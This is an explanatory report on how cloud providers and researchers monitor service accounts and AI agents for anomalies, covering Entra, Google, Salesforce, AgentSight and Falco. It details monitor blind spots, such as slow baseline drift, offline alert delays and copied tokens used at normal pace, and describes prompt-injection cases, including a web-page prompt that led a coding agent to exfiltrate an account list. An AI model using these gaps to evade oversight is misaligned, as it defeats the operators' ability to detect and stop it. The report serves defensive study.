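Microsoft calls a service account a service principal in Entra ID, its login service. According to Microsoft, Entra ID's detector for suspicious sign-ins learns the account's normal pattern over 2 to 60 days. It then compares each new sign-in with that pattern by network address, network operator, country, client program, requested resource and credential type. It also checks whether the sign-in has moved between an ordinary network and a hosting company's.

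Under Microsoft's rule, one unfamiliar property is enough to raise an alert. In the hand-built baseline, an unusual value adds to a total, and low scores elsewhere cannot cancel it, but the total may still fall short of the threshold. Microsoft's rule is easier to explain to an analyst, but many harmless changes could trigger it, such as a program moving to a new server, getting a new type of credential or starting to use another database.

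Other detectors look for unusual changes that a service principal makes to the company's directory of users and programs. They also look for unusual traffic to Graph, the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data. Some alerts need no baseline. For example, Microsoft searches public code and leaked data for passwords and keys and checks whether they still work.

The detectors do not cover managed identities, which are service accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud stores and replaces for the customer. They cover applications that an outside supplier connects to many customers, as Salesloft did with Drift. However, Microsoft's automatic risk-based block works only on applications registered in the customer's own directory and used only there, so an administrator who received an alert about a supplier's application would have to disable it by hand.

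Customers without the premium licence receive all of these alerts but only limited details, so an analyst may struggle to tell a theft from a software update. These customers are still better off than most victims of Storm-0558 in 2023, who had no log of the activity.

Microsoft has a separate set of six detections for AI agents with identities in Entra. Microsoft says it determines a baseline for each agent's normal activity, but does not say how long this takes. Two of the detections compare the agent with its past behaviour. One flags access to resources the agent does not usually use, and the other flags more sign-ins than usual. Three others flag failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, sign-ins on behalf of a user Microsoft considers risky, and known attack patterns. The sixth is triggered when an administrator confirms that the agent is compromised.

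The list has no detection for an unfamiliar network or client program, two of the main features Microsoft checks for service principals. It is unclear from Microsoft's description whether the service principal checks also apply to agents. If they don't, a thief who copied an agent's token and requested only its usual resources, at its usual pace, would trigger an alert only by matching a known attack pattern.

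Counting sign-ins also gives only a rough picture of an agent's work, because an agent can sign in once and make hundreds of calls with the token it receives. An unusually busy session may therefore not produce an unusual number of sign-ins. All six detections are "offline", meaning Microsoft runs them after the sign-in, so an agent that calls many systems in seconds may have finished before the alert appears.

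After an alert, a Microsoft Entra administrator can disable the agent or confirm that it is compromised. Confirming the compromise sets the agent's risk to High, and Entra then refuses it access if the company has a policy that blocks high-risk agents. Without such a policy, the alert does not restrict the agent's access, because Entra, according to Microsoft, allows every agent's token requests by default.

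Such a policy can block legitimate agents, because they can also behave anomalously. For example, a reporting agent might read a new database for the first time because its owner asked it to. If the company blocks the agent automatically, it loses the report as well as the time an analyst spends on the false alarm. Microsoft nevertheless rates the policy's effect on users as low, on the grounds that it blocks only agents that behave anomalously and "legitimate agents are unaffected".

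### Google Security Command Center

Google's Event Threat Detection reads a customer's logs as they come in and reports what it finds in near-real time. Google always logs administrative changes. Some detectors also need logs of who read which data, and customers may have to enable these themselves.

Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* lists sliding-window profiling among its methods, so old activity eventually drops out. This differs from halving the counts because an event can keep its full weight until it leaves the window. Alerts based on an identity's past activity include "New Geography", "New User Agent" (a new client program) and "New API Method" (a new type of call), and Google Cloud has versions for AI services.

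Google also monitors impersonation between accounts. A service account can impersonate another, temporarily using the other's permissions, and the second account can impersonate a third. An attacker can use such a chain to reach permissions that the first account lacks. Google therefore reports unusually long chains, although it acknowledges that they are normal in some organisations.

Google has a separate rule for dormant accounts, like the one the hand-built baseline needed. If a service account acts after more than 180 days of inactivity, the alert has High severity, however ordinary the action. An annual job, such as one that closes the company's books each January, would trigger this rule every year unless the team made an exception for it.

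Google's documentation listed its detectors for AI agents as still in preview. Most of them look for predefined actions, such as scanning a network for open ports, exporting a database outside the organisation, or repeatedly trying changes that the agent's permissions forbid. An agent that looks up its own permissions triggers a Low-severity alert if Google's systems allow the request and a High-severity one if they refuse it. These rules need no history, so they work as soon as an agent starts running. But they treat every agent alike, so an agent whose job is to test the company's network will set off the port-scanning alert each time it works.

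The Security Command Center writes an alert, which the customer can forward to other systems or to a program that responds automatically. Analysts can build their own baseline in a separate product, Google Security Operations. Google Cloud gives the example of a rule that fires when an account's successful logins in one hour exceed its 30-day average by three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the hourly number usually varies. If an account averages 20 logins an hour with a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 35. For an agent that has the same average but works in bursts, with a standard deviation of 60, the limit is 200, so a thief using its account could log in many more times without triggering the rule.

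The analyst can also look up on how many previous days the account performed an action. This distinguishes a new action from an infrequent one, since both can have an average close to zero.

### What the providers do not disclose

AWS, Microsoft and Google describe what these detectors look for but give no false-positive rate, detection rate or precision. The severity label ranks how serious the activity would be if it were an attack, so a High alert can be wrong more often than a Low one.

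AWS came closest to publishing a result in 2021, when it claimed that its new model reduced alerts about anomalous account activity by over 50% on average while monitoring over 300% more. This compares the model with its predecessor, so customers cannot calculate its precision. If the old model raised 1,000 alerts, 10 of them genuine, and the new one raised 500 and kept all 10, precision would rise from 1% to 2%. If it kept only 5, precision would stay at 1%. AWS said the new alerts were more likely to represent real malicious activity, but gave no figure.

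If hourly logins followed a bell curve, about 0.135% of hours would exceed Google's three-standard-deviation limit by chance. That would be about one false alarm a month for a single account, or about 32 a day for a company with 1,000 service accounts. Real logins come in bursts and follow working hours, so the true number could be very different.

A customer can measure some of this itself. If its analysts record how each alert turned out, it can calculate the alerts' precision. The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. The customer can stage a theft with one of its own tokens and see which alerts fire, much as CISA did when it imitated Storm-0558. However, this only tests attacks the customer thinks of.

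### New, shared and changing accounts

A new account has no history to compare with. In the hand-built baseline, every value starts at a probability of one in 50, or 5.6 bits, so the first call gets the same score whatever values it contains. After ten calls, a never-seen network still scores only 5.9 bits. No single feature can reach the threshold of 12 until the account has made about 4,050 calls. A busy agent might make that many in an afternoon, but a script that runs monthly might never reach that number. GuardDuty does not examine activity from before the customer turned it on, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty FAQs*, so on the first day it has no history even for a ten-year-old account.

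One remedy is to start the account with the pooled counts of similar accounts, scaled down to 1,000 calls. A network that none of them has used then scores 10 bits on the account's first call. This would suit agents that a company creates for one task and deletes the same day. Microsoft's agent platform uses blueprints to manage such identities, and agents from the same blueprint would be natural peers, but Microsoft doesn't say whether its baselines pool them. Until there is enough history, the team has to rely mostly on fixed rules and a short permission list.

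When several programs share an account, the networks and call types each one uses look normal for all of them. A thief can combine these freely, so a strange write may go unnoticed. The best remedy is a separate account for each program. If that is impractical, the team can split the log by client program and build a baseline for each, though a thief can evade this by copying a program's name.

Drift has the opposite effect, making harmless activity look strange. Microsoft says that sign-ins after an authorised configuration change might trigger its alert. In the hand-built baseline, when a program moves to a new network, its first call from there scores 13.3 bits for the network alone. If the system adds each call to the counts immediately, the score falls to 9.8 after ten calls and 3.5 after a thousand. A company that moves 300 programs in one weekend will still get hundreds of alerts before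 the scores settle, and a real theft that weekend would be hard to find among them.

The team can prevent much of this by recording planned changes where the monitoring system can read them, then grouping the resulting alerts so that an analyst can close them together. The analyst should still check that the new network is the one in the plan. Microsoft gives administrators two ways to close an alert about an agent. "Confirm safe" marks the alert as a false positive and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, which suits a permanent move. If an analyst uses it on a thief's activity by mistake, the system will avoid flagging similar activity by the thief. "Dismiss" suits a one-off event such as a security test, because the system will still flag similar activity later.

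All of these remedies depend on the account having regular behaviour to learn. An agent that plans its own steps may change them with every request, and the providers' descriptions do not show whether agents are predictable enough for a baseline.

### When the intruder is already there

A baseline can also include an attacker's activity from the start. Suppose a thief made 200 of the 10,000 calls the team collected. His network then scores 5.6 bits instead of 13.3, and his calls fall below the threshold. A company that turns on GuardDuty because it suspects a break-in takes this risk, since the service has no earlier, clean activity to learn from.

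Peer comparison helps if the thief has only one account, because the network he connects from will still be unusual for the other accounts. An analyst can also read the profile and check whether someone can explain each entry. GuardDuty makes this fairly practical by showing up to 20 of an identity's most common calls. If a thief made only two or three calls, they may not appear on that list, but they will also have changed the baseline less.

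A thief can later shift a clean baseline by proceeding slowly, as Axelsson warned. After ten unnoticed calls, the score for calls from his network has already fallen to 9.8 bits. The team can slow this by leaving flagged calls out of the counts until an analyst has closed the alert, and by adding other calls only after a delay of, say, two weeks. It can also keep a copy of the baseline from six months ago and score new calls against both the copy and the current baseline. Each measure makes the system slower to accept harmless changes, so it will raise more false alarms after a move to new servers.

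The easiest precaution is to replace the account's credentials just before the learning period begins. A thief who has only a copied token then loses access, so the system starts with clean data. This precaution fails if the thief can also read the new token where the company stores it, as the intruder in Drift's systems may have been able to do.

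## Salesforce's baselines for agents, and whether agents are predictable

Salesforce has tried to learn baselines for agents on a large scale. Customers use its Agentforce platform to build their own agents, which work with the records they keep in Salesforce. At the [un]prompted security conference in San Francisco on 4 March 2026, two Salesforce data scientists, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, explained how they look for misuse of these agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) reports that their system filters 1.8 million prompts a day down to fewer than 30 alerts without reading the prompts, which are customer data.

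The prompts go to more than 12,000 agents a day, and the team monitors 55,000 customer organisations, according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a wiki's write-up of the transcript of the talk of the same name. Each customer designs its agents differently, so Salesforce cannot define normal agent behaviour in advance. The team mainly wanted to catch agents that do harm with permissions they properly hold. A filter that looks for malicious wording would miss many of these cases, because an innocent prompt can lead an agent to pull far more data than its user needs.

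### One session, three baselines

The model scores whole sessions. It measures how often the agent called the database, what proportion of the available data it read, and how rarely agents open the columns it opened. It also uses Salesforce's flags for fields that hold personal data. It compares the session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation, and measures each difference in standard deviations. Salesforce updates these baselines overnight.

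Older user behaviour analytics had no separate baseline for the agent. Salesforce could not have built one from its early engineering logs, which recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it. The security team had to persuade engineers to log the user, the agent and the action together.

The team built a calculator for the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones, but this feature failed. On Agentforce the agents write the queries, so the complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. Simple counts of calls and of visits to sensitive fields worked better. Two months later, the abstract for *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) described a proof of concept with more than 30 features, including keywords in queries, network addresses and warnings from the filters that screen prompts. It used k-means clustering to group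 agents with similar behaviour and find those that deviate.

### Two queries that need different baselines

Suppose a retailer has two agents. The order agent looks up a customer's purchases and reads an average of 4 records a session, with a standard deviation of 3. The reporting agent compiles lists and reads an average of 400, with a standard deviation of 100. Across all the retailer's users and agents, the average is 60 records a session, with a standard deviation of 90.

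A support manager averages about 50 records a session, with a standard deviation of 20, and a warehouse clerk averages 20, with a standard deviation of 40. One day, the order agent reads 40 records in a session under the manager's name, and the reporting agent produces a list of 420 customers at the clerk's request. Each score is the number of records minus that person's average, divided by their standard deviation.

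| Session | Records | User score | Agent score | Organisation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager uses order agent | 40 | −0.5 | 12 | −0.2 |
| Clerk uses reporting agent | 420 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 |

The manager's query is normal for her but very unusual for the order agent. She may have found a new use for the agent, or hidden instructions in a customer's message may have made it collect other people's orders. The clerk's query is routine for the reporting agent but unusual for him. He may be covering for a colleague, or someone may have stolen his login. The team would miss the first case with only a user baseline and the second with only an agent baseline.

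The team then has to combine the scores. According to the write-up, an alert's priority depends on the combined deviations, but the write-up gives no formula. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide for customers who analyse their own logs, suggests a weighted sum. It combines different findings about one user, such as a jump in the number of rows read and access to a new kind of record, and each customer chooses the weights. A weighted sum would also work for three identities. If the retailer counts negative scores as zero and weights the baselines equally, the manager's session scores 12 and the clerk's 14.2. If it doubles the weight of the agent's baseline, they score 24 and 14.4, so an analyst with time for only one alert would open the manager's instead of the clerk's.

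A stricter rule would require all three scores to be high, and it would miss both sessions. It could also flag harmless work, because all three scores use the same record count and tend to rise together. A harmless annual stocktake that reads 5,000 records, for example, would be unusual for the employee, the agent and the retailer at once. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same wiki, describes a deviation on all three baselines as nearly impossible by chance, which would be true if the scores were independent.

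Changing how a system weights its signals can reduce false alarms more than combining them does. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and 23 services and staged attacks on it. Separate baselines for each person, device and program raised 317 false alarms a day. A system that combined signals from linked identities, including some from hand-written rules, raised 290. When the system gave much less weight to signals that fired often, it raised only 30 and caught just as many attacks. The simulation had complete logs, which real companies rarely have, and its identities were not AI agents.

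### What fewer than 30 alerts a day means

The ratio of prompts to alerts, about 60,000 to one, doesn't show how many alerts were genuine, so it isn't a signal-to-noise ratio, although the wiki calls it one. A program that picked 30 sessions at random would produce the same ratio. The speakers recommended simulating different settings and choosing the ones that produce the desired number of alerts, so the ratio partly reflects how many alerts the team wanted.

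Even if all 30 alerts were false and each concerned a different agent, only one agent in 400 would raise a false alarm on a given day. That is a light load for an operation of Salesforce's size. But the talk gave no detection rate, so the model may raise few alerts because it misses attacks. The team had begun to record whether past alerts were correct, and planned an exercise in which Salesforce staff would attack agents in a controlled environment.

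The model was still a pilot and ran in batches, so an alert came 12 to 24 hours after the activity. An alert about the Drift thief's first login would have come in time, but one about his main export would have come too late. The team plans to score sessions while they run. The system would then end any session that looks "statistically impossible", which might well include the retailer's stocktake, and revoke its token without waiting for an analyst.

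A second agent explains each alert's figures to the investigator in plain English. The team kept the scoring simple for this reason, accepting that a more complex model might have been more accurate.

### The case for regular agents, and the SANS objection

The wiki's account of the talk also claims that agents are more constrained and predictable than people, so baselines for agents give substantially fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone. It gives no figures. The great variety of agents on the platform doesn't contradict the claim, because each of the 12,000 agents can differ from the others and still do much the same thing every day.

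The wiki's claim that regular behaviour reduces false alarms is right if the retailer first decides what size of theft it wants to catch. Suppose it wants an alert whenever a session reads more than 40 records. On the manager's baseline, about 69% of her normal sessions would trigger one, while the order agent's almost never would. If the retailer instead sets each limit at three standard deviations above the average, the order agent triggers an alert above 13 records and the manager above 110. If both sets of counts follow a bell curve, harmless sessions then exceed the two limits equally often, but the order agent's limit catches much smaller thefts.

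Valenzuela takes the opposite view in *The Agent Identity Problem*, an article for the security training organisation SANS. He argues that people keep a schedule and have physical limits, and that a service account usually has one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls. Agents "break both models" because they adapt, run continuously and often have broader access than any one person. He adds that a hijacked agent still passes the usual identity checks. In his example, an agent summarises a contract containing hidden instructions to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. The user gets a normal summary, and the logs look clean.

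Yet he also recommends baselines for agents, covering their request volume, usual calls, destinations and hours. An agent that suddenly requests an entire database, he writes, shows the same signals as a compromised human account. His contract example involves a new destination, so the baseline he recommends could catch it if the company logs the agent's network traffic. His objection therefore applies much more strongly to using a person's or a service account's baseline for an agent than to using a baseline learned from that agent. An executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, takes a similar position in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, arguing that teams should ask what is unusual for the specific agent. Activity at 3 a.m., for example, may be suspicious for an employee but routine for an agent.

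### How much an agent varies on the same task

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured some of this variation. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. One task was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

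He compared the order in which the agents called their tools across runs. Two runs with identical sequences score 1, and two four-step runs that differ in one tool score 0.75. The average was 0.87. The arguments the agents gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with an average score of 0.69. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored 0.79 for order and 0.52 for arguments, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 for clear requests.

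This supports the view that a narrow job makes an agent more regular. It does not show that agents are more regular than people, because Yagubyan tested no people. He also repeated identical requests, whereas a working agent receives different ones, so its behaviour probably varies more than he measured. He tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and changing the model can itself alter an agent's behaviour.

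Some of the variation would not affect Salesforce's model. If an agent searches for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next, the arguments differ but the number of records may be the same. Differences in the order in which agents call tools are a bigger problem. Yagubyan found that agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where the order was most consistent and 61.2% where it was less consistent. The experiment included no attacks, so an alert on an unusual order would have been a false positive, often caused by an agent getting its task wrong.

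Yagubyan suggests checking only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the runs that diverged had done so by then. That may help a developer find unreliable agents. It is less useful against instructions hidden in the contract, since the agent has to open the contract before it can follow them, and its first calls may be normal.

### Three agents with different amounts of history

The retailer's order agent is the best case for a baseline because it has few tools and most of its requests are clear. After the 14 days of noisy alerts that Salesforce tells analysts to expect from a new agent, a session that reads 40 records should be easy to spot. However, a thief could read one customer's order in each of 40 sessions, and every session would look normal. To catch the thief, the retailer would need to count how many different customers one user asks about in a day. A product recall could cause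 a false alarm by tripling the agent's daily traffic, although the number of records per session might hardly change.

A general coding agent is much closer to what Valenzuela describes. It may correct one line one day, then rewrite a program and read hundreds of files the next. If it reads 60 files a session on average, with a standard deviation of 80, a thief who has it copy 200 files scores only 1.75 standard deviations above the average. A limit low enough to catch the theft would also flag ordinary work.

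It can also be hard to tell which activity belongs to the agent. In one test in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an agent and an ordinary program run the same script through the same shell, with the same pattern of connections, and differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that ignores that service has to flag both or neither. This makes it even harder to learn a separate baseline for a coding agent that shares its developer's account.

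Some of the coding agent's behaviour may still be regular. It might contact the same code server and software repositories every day, and have no reason to export customer records. A team can monitor those features and ignore the number of files. Valenzuela also recommends honey tokens, which are decoy credentials that no legitimate task requires. They need no baseline. He considers any contact with one unambiguous evidence that something is wrong. That seems too strong for a coding agent, because a harmless search through every file in a project could open the file containing the decoy. An attempt to log in with the decoy would be much better evidence.

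The hardest case is an agent that exists for 30 seconds. The security chief of a software company raised it in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, and said that a team may see network traffic from such an agent without knowing which agent produced it. The agent may have been one of several layers of programs that started one another. It also never gets a baseline of its own, because Salesforce's warm-up takes 14 days.

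The agent's user and organisation may already have baselines, though, and the company can pool the history of agents started from the same template. Pooling works well if every copy does the same job, such as resizing an image. If each copy receives new instructions, the template's baseline may be as wide as the coding agent's. The team also has to respond differently, because there is no agent left to disable when an overnight alert appears. It has to find and revoke whatever login started the agent, which it can do only if the log linked the two.

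### What security teams report

A November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI suggests that many companies are not yet ready to test any of this. Of the 525 security professionals surveyed, all at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents, according to IT Brew. Help Net Security reported that about half said their organisations kept baselines for agents and about half said they kept them for service accounts, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

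Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it benefits if companies think they lack it. The answers are the respondents' own judgements, and some are hard to reconcile. 87% said that baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, even though fewer kept baselines for agents and service accounts than for user sign-ins. Nearly half rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. Different kinds of agent could explain that split, since a company with one order agent has an easier task than one with hundreds of coding agents, but the published results do not separate them.

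Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations struggle because they lack a good grasp of which agents they have, an explanation that has little to do with how predictable agents are. She advises them to list their agents and give each one an owner, who should then define what is normal for it. Valenzuela also recommends starting with an inventory, and cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 21% of organisations kept a real-time list of their agents.

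## AgentSight: tracing the code an agent runs from the operating system

A coding agent does most of its work by starting other programs. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a session in which an agent completed five rounds of work in ten seconds. In each round, the model chose a command, and the agent ran it in a new shell (a program that runs text commands) and sent the result back to the model. The developer saw one response, while the sensor on the machine recorded 64 program starts, several network connections and a process tree several levels deep.

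Web servers and databases rarely need to open a shell, so a program that opens one has long been a useful sign of a break-in. Falco, an open-source sensor that compares events on a machine with hand-written rules, has an alert for this called "Shell spawned by untrusted binary". Falco's *Default Rules* warns that the alert can be noisy, and the rule has about twenty exceptions, such as scheduled jobs, package installers and database backups. The rule monitors only the programs on a list, which each team can change. If a team added its coding agent to the list, a session like the one above would raise an alert every two seconds, but without the agent on the list, the rule would raise no alert when an attacker took the agent over.

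Investigating each alert would not help much, because a command does not show what the developer asked for. A shell command that changes the login code may be fixing a bug or adding a back door. AgentSight, a research system from 2025, records the developer's request and the actions that follow, and links them.

### Normal sequences of system calls

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something the program cannot do alone, such as open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Malicious code also has to make system calls to do damage, so monitoring them is a good way to detect it.

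In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) learned a baseline of system calls for individual programs. They recorded a program's normal calls and noted, for each call, which others had followed it one, two or more places later. Their example uses this short trace and looks three places ahead:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call "mmap" makes a file or an empty area available in memory, and "getrlimit" asks how much of a resource the program may use.) They then changed the fourth call from "mmap" to "open". This creates six new pairings with the calls around it:

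| Pair | Places apart | In the baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open, then the new open | 3 | no |
| read, then the new open | 2 | no |
| mmap, then the new open | 1 | yes |
| the new open, then open | 1 | no |
| the new open, then getrlimit | 2 | no |
| the new open, then mmap | 3 | yes |

A trace of eight calls contains 7 pairs one place apart, 6 pairs two places apart and 5 pairs three places apart, for a total of 18. Four of these pairs are new, so the trace scores 4/18, or 22%.

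The main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the baseline for sequences of six calls had only about 1,500 entries. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Ordinary runs of other programs, such as a web server and a file-transfer program, differed from sendmail's baseline in about 5% to 32% of pairs.

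Successful attacks on sendmail scored between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two mail accounts kept forwarding a message to each other, scored 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the weakest attack would also have flagged the fault. Forrest and colleagues reported no false-positive rate and had not yet tried the method on a mail server in regular use.

### Why fixed code matters

The method works because most programs have fixed code, which makes its system calls at fixed places. A mail program, for example, handles different messages with the same instructions.

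The program that runs a coding agent has fixed code too, and so do many of the tools it starts, such as a compiler. But when the agent writes and runs a Python script, the system calls depend on the script as well as on Python, so a baseline learned from earlier scripts may not cover new ones. Hernández and Lo Prete similarly consider the agent as a whole closer to an interactive user than to a conventional program, because its prompt determines what it does and changes with every interaction.

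Forrest's method also ignores the arguments of a call, so opening a build log and opening a file of passwords look the same. A hijacked agent can do a lot of harm with ordinary calls in an ordinary order. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, and an agent that follows hidden instructions with its user's permissions is similar.

A newer paper, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026), tested several detectors, including Falco and one that flags new sequences, on agents doing coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance. In the attacks, a compromised agent altered its own memory, instructions or settings. Such changes are hard to judge because agents also update these files legitimately. The detectors with broad coverage flagged a substantial part of the harmless activity, and the more selective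 ones missed some kinds of attack. Adjusting the baseline to each kind of work helped only modestly. Chen and colleagues concluded that the operating system records enough information, but generic detectors lack the context to judge it.

### How AgentSight records the request and the action

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the context from the agent's conversation with its model. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. Before running each program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't. The agent needs no changes and does not have to report anything about itself.

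Suppose again that a developer asks an agent why last night's build failed. The agent encrypts the request before sending it to the model, so a device on the network would capture only scrambled data. AgentSight instead attaches probes to two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, one that takes the agent's text just before encryption and one that returns text to the agent just after decryption. It copies the readable text at both points and reassembles answers that arrive in pieces.

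A second set of probes records when programs on the machine start, which files they open and which network addresses they connect to. A busy machine produces far too many events to keep, so AgentSight builds a process tree inside the kernel and discards events that do not come from the agent or its descendants.

AgentSight then has two streams, one of text and one of actions, and links them with three kinds of evidence:

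- **Process tree.** If the agent started a shell and the shell started a search program, the search belongs to the agent.
- **Timing.** AgentSight looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the model's answer.
- **Matching text.** If the answer contains a file name, web address or command that also appears in a system call, they probably belong together.

In the example, the model answers with a command to search the build log. A tenth of a second later, the agent starts a shell with that command, and the shell starts a search program that opens the log. AgentSight links the shell to the model's answer by timing and matching text, and uses the process tree to link the search program to the shell. If the search runs for ten minutes, most of its file accesses fall outside the time window, but the process tree still covers them. AgentSight therefore does much of the matching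 between Claude Code's log and the operating system's log that an investigator would otherwise do by hand.

Zheng and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that the three signals together "definitively establish" what caused what. A process tree proves which program started another, but not which sentence in a long conversation led the model to ask for it. Zheng and colleagues also did not measure how often the links were correct. The tree can miss scripts that the agent schedules. If the agent asks the machine's scheduler to run a script at midnight, the scheduler starts the script, so the script is not the agent's descendant and AgentSight's filter would probably discard its actions.

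Finally, AgentSight writes the linked events into a log and gives it to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. The second model checks whether the actions make sense for the task and looks for other problems, such as an agent stuck in a loop. It returns an explanation and a confidence score. Because this analysis takes time, it runs separately from the agent's work. AgentSight can therefore warn about a theft, but it does not pause the agent during the analysis.

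### What the AgentSight tests measured

To measure the slowdown, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on a Linux server and gave it three tasks. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand a code collection | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
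| Compile a code collection | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper bases its claim of less than 3% on the average of 2.9%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. An agent's running time also varies, so with three runs a gap of one second could easily be chance. The results still suggest that recording slows the agent only slightly. They do not include the cost of running the second model, which may be the larger expense if it has to read the log of every session.

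Zheng and colleagues ran one attack as the security test. They told an agent to download and build a program, and the project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read a system file that lists user accounts and send it to an outside server, on the pretext that this was a build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions were inconsistent with its stated goal.

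An outline of tool calls can easily hide this kind of attack. The test was also favourable, since building a program rarely requires sending a list of accounts to a stranger. If the developer had asked the agent to upload a backup, the second model would have had to judge the destination and the choice of files, which is much harder.

The other two tests concerned wasted work. In one, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments, and the second model correctly identified the loop of errors. In the other, AgentSight followed six coding agents working together and produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed agents waiting for each other's files, and Zheng and colleagues judged that clearer roles could save time and money.

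None of these tests measured a false-positive rate. That would have required running many harmless sessions, including unusual ones, and counting how often the second model classified them as attacks.

### Results from related systems

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea behind AgentSight, though not AgentSight itself, on a much larger scale in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They ran a Claude agent in 4,047 sessions, some harmless and some containing one of 17 kinds of attack. For each session they kept the system calls, the agent's conversation and the list of tools it was offered. They trained or prompted ten detectors with only the system calls, only the conversation and tool list, or all three.

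System calls alone were useful, but combining them with the conversation generally worked better than using either alone. Each was weak on some attacks that were visible in the other. For example, a tampered tool can copy a user's passwords while doing the requested job properly, so nothing in the conversation looks wrong. An instruction hidden in a tool's description is text, and it may change what the agent says without causing any strange activity on the machine.

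King and colleagues also found that the median harmless session and the median malicious session had matching values on the most useful system-call measures. The two groups differed only in their more extreme sessions. A team that set its threshold near the average would therefore get many false alarms for little gain.

Two systems that block system calls, rather than reporting them afterwards, do have false-positive figures. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes one in which a language model decides whether a suspicious system call fits the tool call that led to it. When there was no attack, the system wrongly blocked at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. If these errors were independent, a session of 20 tool calls would have about a 50% chance of at least one.

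These errors are less serious for a system that blocks requests than for one that alerts an analyst. Only 7.45% of them made the tool fail, or 0.25% of all harmless tool calls, because shell tools usually carry on when the kernel refuses one request. If every refusal became an alert, an analyst would have to review them all. The system can also allow requests it should refuse. In one test, the model allowed a harmless read of a processor setting, and the system extended that permission to the whole folder. A malicious tool later read another setting there without any check.

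*Tether* (2026) instead checks system calls against explicit rules, with no model to judge them. On one set of tests it caught all 199 attacks and flagged 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%). But of the 74 false positives in its wider evaluation, 17 came from reads of secret files. Some of these reads came from commands that search every file on the machine for a word, which open the secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls. AgentSight's second model might recognise from the conversation that the agent was only searching for a word, but nobody has measured how often it would.

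### Falco and Google's sensors in production

Falco also records system calls, and its rules can use the process tree. A team can therefore limit a rule to programs that a coding agent started, once it can recognise the agent, which takes some work. Hernández and Lo Prete, whose employer Sysdig sells a managed version of Falco's rules, found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each look different in a process list. Gemini CLI runs under the same interpreter as many other programs. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes another method, looking for a program that contacts a known model service and has a shell among its child processes.

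Once Sysdig could recognise the agents, it wrote rules for four situations:

- somebody installs a coding agent
- a program outside the agent opens the folder where the agent keeps its access tokens
- the agent reads a sensitive file
- somebody starts the agent with its safety controls turned off

None of these rules needs a baseline, so it matters less that an agent's work keeps changing. The rule about starting an agent without safety controls can raise an alert before the agent has done anything. It would also fire for every automated job that uses those settings on purpose, unless the team adds an exception. Sysdig says it tuned the rules on production systems but gives no false-positive rate, and it describes learned profiles of agents as promising but still a challenge.

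The Falco project also offers Prempti, an experimental tool for coding agents. It checks a tool call before the agent executes it, then allows it, refuses it or asks the developer. It needs no administrator rights, but Grasso acknowledges in *Introducing Prempti* that it works only from the tool call as the agent declares it. If the agent writes, compiles and runs a malicious program, Prempti records the compile and run commands but nothing the program does. He recommends Falco's kernel sensor for monitoring the program's behaviour. *TraceAegis* (2025) also works from tool calls alone, and learns their normal order.

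Google monitors agents that customers run on its platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, a watcher process collects information about programs, scripts and code libraries while the agent runs. Some detectors compare programs with a catalogue of known malware, and others look for fixed signs of an attack, such as a search for private keys. A machine-learning model also classifies Bash and Python scripts as malicious or not, which could catch attack scripts that aren't in any catalogue.

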